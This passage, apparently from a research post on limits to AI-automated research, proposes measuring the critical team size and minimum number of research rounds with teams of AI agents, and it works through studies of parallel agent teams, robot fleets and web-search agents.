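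Each loop adds a finite amount, so infinite growth in a finite time would require infinitely many loops. If the loop takes two years, then one year, then six months, and keeps halving, infinitely many loops fit into four years. If loops can never get shorter than some fixed minimum, only a finite number fit, and growth over that time is finite. Growth can still be faster than exponential, because each loop may achieve more than the one before.

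This is much like the minimum number of steps in training. A larger workforce may increase what each loop achieves, but it can't make up for loops that haven't happened. Even so, the limit allows rapid progress. If loops could never take less than three months and each one made AI ten times better by some measure, a year would still bring a ten-thousandfold improvement.

Training time is the most obvious candidate for a minimum on the time between model generations. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more, and that there is no direct evidence on how much such delays would hold back progress. Developers can avoid some of these delays by improving an existing model instead of training a new one. Eth and Davidson expect shorter runs to become more valuable as progress speeds up. If training became 30 times more efficient, for example, developers could make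 the run 3 times shorter and use the remaining factor of 10 to train a larger model. Each generation could then arrive sooner than the last, but Forethought expects the time between generations to reach a minimum eventually.

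## How to measure the limit with teams of AI agents

Forecasts of automated research depend heavily on N_crit, but hardly anyone has tried to measure it. Measuring it with human researchers would be almost impossible, because nobody can give the same project to fifty laboratories of different sizes that all start with the same knowledge. AI agents make it feasible because an experimenter can start 1, 8 or 64 copies of an agent on a problem, erase everything they learned, and start again.

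### The procedure

The steps below adapt the fixed-target method from neural network training. No published study of research agents seems to have followed all of them.

1. Choose a task that a computer can score, and fix a target score before the first run. A single agent should need many rounds to reach it.
2. Run teams of very different sizes, with each agent running one experiment per round.
3. Tune the way the agents coordinate separately at each size, then measure the best method on fresh runs.
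4. Repeat every size several times, and report the runs that never reach the target along with the others.
5. Record the rounds, experiments and hours each run takes to reach the target.
6. Plot the number of rounds against 1/N, where N is the number of experiments per round.

If research follows the batch-size curve, the points in the last step lie on a straight line with intercept S_min and slope E_min. The hours matter too, because rounds may get longer as a team grows. Asynchronous teams have no clear rounds, but dividing the hours by the typical time between one agent's experiments gives a rough count of rounds.

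The third step serves the same purpose as tuning the learning rate at every batch size. In *AREAL-RSI*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) had four agents write fast programs for graphics chips in three ways: working separately, sharing findings, or sharing findings while holding different research roles. In seven comparisons with separate work, sharing alone produced a faster program five times and a slower one twice, with the slower programs up to 31 per cent slower. Sharing with roles produced the fastest program all seven times. The experiment used one team size and no repeated runs, so it can't show where a limit lies, but a study that used only plain sharing could easily mistake bad coordination for a limit.

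Session length also needs tuning. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks and found that extending a session eventually improves results no faster than spending the same computing power on independent attempts. The paper uses the point where this happens to set the number and length of parallel sessions.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a team of 4 agents reaches the target in 60 rounds and a team of 8 in 40. Then

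60 = S_min + E_min/4

40 = S_min + E_min/8

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 20 = E_min/8, so E_min is 160, S_min is 20 and N_crit is 160/20 = 8.

A power law fits the same two measurements just as well. In that fit, each doubling of the team cuts the number of rounds by a third, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.58 in the growth models.

| Agents | Rounds, straight line | Rounds, power law | Experiments if the line is right |
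|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 60 | 240 |
| 8 | 40 | 40 | 320 |
| 32 | 25 | 18 | 800 |
| 128 | 21 | 8 | 2,720 |

A third measurement, with 128 agents, can distinguish between the line and the power law. A result of about 21 rounds would rule out the power law, and about 8 would rule out the line. With five-minute experiments, this run would use at most about 230 chip-hours, so a university could afford to repeat it.

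Each measurement needs repeating because agents' results vary from run to run. Suppose the standard deviation between runs with the same number of agents is 20 per cent of the average. With one run at 4 agents and one at 8, the estimate of S_min would be 20 give or take 20, which is too uncertain to be useful. Sixteen runs at each size would reduce the error to 5. One run with a single agent and one with 64 would do slightly better than those 32 runs, because a team of 64 is so close to the minimum. Adding a middle size tests whether the line is the right shape. On the line, one agent needs 180 rounds, 8 need 40 and 64 need 22.5, whereas a power law through the two ends would give 64 rounds for 8 agents.

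### Teams timed to a target

An experiment with real robots comes closest to this design. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) paired each two-armed robot with its own AI coding agent and ran fleets of 1, 4 and 8 pairs. The agents wrote and trained control programs, tested them on the robots, and copied promising changes from each other. In a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, going from one robot to eight cut the time to a full score from about 5 hours to 2. In another, where it puts pins into small holes, the time to near-perfect success fell from more than 1.5 hours to about 40 minutes.

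If we treat hours as rounds, a straight line through the block times gives a minimum of 1.6 hours and an N_crit of about 2. The pin times give about 33 minutes and an N_crit just below 2. These are rough calculations from rounded times, and power laws through the same pairs of times are equally possible. The fleet of four can hardly show which is right, since the line predicts 2.4 hours for it on the block task and the power law predicts 2.7. With 64 robots, the line would predict 1.6 hours and the power law 0.8.

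Coordination also takes up part of those hours. In larger fleets, agents spent more of their time summarising each other's work, and each robot was in use for a smaller share of the time. The agents' token use per minute rose roughly in proportion to fleet size up to four, then much faster. Time to target could therefore level off even if the number of rounds kept falling.

Lin, Liew and colleagues (2026), in *W&D*, tested more team sizes, but on web searches, which are much simpler than experiments. An AI agent answered 100 hard questions. In each turn it made between one and eight calls at once, each to search the web or read a page, and saw all the results before its next turn. The second and third columns below are for runs with a limit of 100 turns. The last column gives, for each number of calls, the lowest average number of turns among the turn limits at which accuracy was at least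 65 per cent.

| Calls per turn | Average turns | Accuracy | Average turns at 65% accuracy or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.7 | 66% | 45.7 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 68% | 26.2 |
| 3 | 23.8 | 68% | 16.0 |
| 5 | 19.9 | 60% | 15.6 |
| 8 | 15.2 | 63% | 13.4 |

Lin and colleagues don't fit a curve to these numbers, so the fits here are new. The second column is close to a straight line when plotted against 1/N, with a minimum of about 12 turns and an N_crit of about 3. The line is within 1.5 turns of every point, while the best power law is off by about 3 turns at one point. But accuracy varies in that column, so the agent was not working to a fixed target. In the last column, where accuracy varies less, the fitted minimum is about 7 turns and N_crit is between 5 and 6.

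So a looser target alone halves the estimate of N_crit. Neither estimate is reliable, because the standard error of each accuracy is nearly 5 percentage points and the averages include questions the agent got wrong. Still, the straight line fits the data better than the power law does, which is encouraging given that the data were collected for another purpose.

### Teams with a fixed budget

Most experiments with parallel research agents fix the time or money and compare final scores. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent, four separate agents, and a team of four that communicated and regularly started afresh. All three had the same total budget, and each ran three times on every task. The table shows average results relative to the single agent.

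| Task | Four separate agents | Team that starts afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Programming contest (score) | 21% higher | 39% higher |
| Program for a simulated chip (running time) | 14% shorter | 23% shorter |
| Optimisation problem (score) | 10% higher | 26% higher |
| Training a small language model (loss) | no real change | 2% lower |

The three gains for separate agents are surprising because, on the training curve, small batches never need more examples in total than large ones. By analogy, one agent with the whole budget should do at least as well as four with a quarter each. One reason it didn't is luck, since single agents' scores varied widely in the programming contest and an experimenter who runs four agents can keep the best result.

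The other reason is that agents made smaller changes as their record of past attempts grew. The single agent's edits soon shrank from around 100 lines to only a few. Tan and colleagues took stalled agents and erased their history, keeping only the best solution. Over the next 30 attempts, a single agent's contest score rose by 4.5 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent if it carried on with its history intact. The team of four's score rose by 9.2 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent. In a fixed-target study, a single agent that never starts afresh would take far more rounds than it needs, which would make parallel work look better than it is.

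*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* covers the widest range of sizes, with up to 100 agents working for 12 hours on tasks such as formal proofs and chip programs. Fifty agents working separately achieved 81 to 100 per cent of the improvement that 100 did. On four tasks the paper also tested single teams that shared a forum, and all four scores fell when the team grew from 64 agents to 100. The batch-size curve levels off but never falls, so it can't describe such a team. Dividing 100 agents into ten separate teams of ten gave scores 8 to 30 per cent higher than keeping them in one team.

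*AutoScientists* (2026) reports a similar decline in much smaller teams. Teams of 14 agents did worse than the best smaller team on every task, and on one task the two smallest teams beat the standard team of nine. It recommends using only as many agents as are needed to occupy the computing power available for experiments.

These fixed-time experiments could still be useful for a fit if their logs record when each team first passed a given score. The experiments with teams of 16 to 100 agents are probably the best existing candidates. The choice of target score would matter a lot, though. On one of those tasks, the average agent scored 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve, so raising the target by half a point could add hours.

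The best-known run on many chips is harder to interpret. It used autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent edits a training script, trains a small language model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the loss falls. One agent did this on 16 chips at once using SkyPilot, a tool for running jobs on cloud chips. According to Claw Times, the agent ran about 910 experiments in eight hours and reached its best result nine times faster than a simulated run on a single chip.

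A single chip could complete at most 96 five-minute experiments in eight hours, so the 16 chips ran at least 9.5 times as many. If the simulation just ran the same experiments one after another, the ninefold gain measures how many experiments the chips could run, not how well the agent used the results. SkyPilot also says the run used two kinds of chip, depending on which was available. A faster chip completes more training in five minutes, which makes scores harder to compare.

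The agent also changed its method. *Scaling Autoresearch with 16 GPUs via SkyPilot* (The Daily Compress, 2026) reports that with one chip the agent tries one change after another, but with 16 it tested grids of 10 to 13 combinations at a time. Such grids can reveal changes that work only together. A fair measurement would need real runs at several sizes, each with a method suited to its size.

### Should a team start wide or finish wide?

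The best batch size grows during neural network training. Lin and colleagues found the opposite for web searches. Their agent answered 74 of the 100 questions correctly when it started with three calls per turn and made fewer later. It answered 68 correctly with three calls throughout, 63 when it started with one and worked up to three, and 72 when it chose the number itself.

This is weak evidence against the training rule. The narrowing plan kept three calls for the first 25 turns, as the constant plan did, and the average question took about 24 turns under both. The plans therefore differed only on questions that took more than 25 turns, and the gap of six correct answers could be chance. The gap of 11 between narrowing and widening is more convincing, but it is still less than twice its standard error if the two sets of answers are treated as separate samples.

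However, searching might differ from training because an agent has many leads to try at the start, but later follows one lead in which each step depends on the last. In training, the same average gets harder to estimate.

In one ENPIRE run on the pin task, an early idea raised the success rate by 10.8 percentage points, while a later one added 0.9. If single trials are equally noisy, detecting a gain twelve times smaller takes 144 times as many trials. As a project matures, a team might therefore do best to test fewer ideas per round and repeat each test more times.

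N_crit could then be very different early and late in a project. An experimenter can test this by saving a half-finished project and starting teams of every size from that point, much as Merrill and colleagues branched test runs from partly trained language models.

### How a study can go wrong

Comparing progress over a fixed number of rounds is misleading when a task gets harder as it proceeds. Suppose each agent runs one experiment per round, and agents working in parallel lose no efficiency. The first improvement takes 10 experiments to find, the second 20 and the third 40. In ten rounds, one agent finds one improvement and seven agents find three, which wrongly suggests that working in parallel is inefficient. With a fixed target of three improvements, one agent needs 70 rounds and seven agents need 10, which correctly shows a sevenfold speedup.

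Since copies of one agent tend to have the same ideas, 64 agents might come up with only 16 different experiments in a round. If repeating an experiment adds nothing, the result belongs at 1/16 on the plot rather than 1/64. Plotting it both ways would help distinguish a limit in the task from a lack of variety among the agents. Giving each agent a different direction at the start, as Zhou, Song and colleagues did with roles, should reduce the duplication.

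Large teams also have more chances to pass a test by luck. In the pin task, agents had to achieve 50 successes in a row. A control program that works 95 per cent of the time has an 8 per cent chance of passing this test. If eight robots running such programs each take the test once, there is a 47 per cent chance that at least one passes. The team would then seem to have reached the target sooner than it did, so every apparent success needs a second test.

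The same problem affects scores that guide a search. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on machine learning competitions, where choosing the final entry by its hidden test score instead of the score the agents had used raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. The paper's own system uses one set of hidden answers to guide the search and another to choose the winner. A study of team size should likewise check the target on data not used in the search.

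A score near its maximum can hide differences between teams. On one task in the experiment with 100 agents, both teams of 50 reached the top score, so the final scores can't show which was faster or whether larger teams would have done better. In the system tested by Hambardzumyan and colleagues, eight chips ran about eight times as many experiments as one, but increasing the time from 24 to 72 hours raised the system's average percentile rank only from 81.5 to 83.1. Those last points may be as hard to gain as many earlier ones. Measuring N_crit at several target scores shows whether it depends on how close the target is to the maximum.

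If a target is too ambitious, small teams may never reach it. Dropping their failed runs would leave only the lucky ones and make small teams look faster than they are.

### Two tests on a small language model

Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. The experimenter would measure each group's progress over a fixed period and look for the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far that size can move, and this result matters most for his theory that the ceiling is movable.

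Trammell warns that such a test must separate the limits of parallel work from the rising difficulty of the problem. Running every group for a fixed period isn't enough to separate them, but the experimenter could also record when each group first reaches targets such as cutting the training time by 10, 20 and 30 per cent. The same runs would then give a separate line for each target.

His other idea is to study past improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a set loss in the shortest time. People could have discovered these improvements at the same time if they work independently of each other, but probably had to find them in sequence if some work only after others.

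In a hypothetical example, a record depends on 12 improvements. Tests show that eight help when added alone to the original program, three help only after one of those eight is in place, and the last helps only after one of the three, so the longest chain of dependent improvements has three steps. A team that tested and added one improvement at a time would have needed at least 12 rounds, while a large enough team might have needed only three. Testing every combination of the 12 would take 4,096 training runs, which is feasible if each takes a few minutes.

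The longest chain gives only a rough estimate of S_min. The true minimum could be higher, because an improvement may work on the original program even though nobody would have thought of it without seeing an earlier result. It could also be lower, because a team that tests combinations can discover in a single round two improvements that work only together. Participants also tune each change to suit the current record, so a change may fail on the original program only because its settings are wrong there. The experimenter would have to retune it before concluding that it depended on the other changes.
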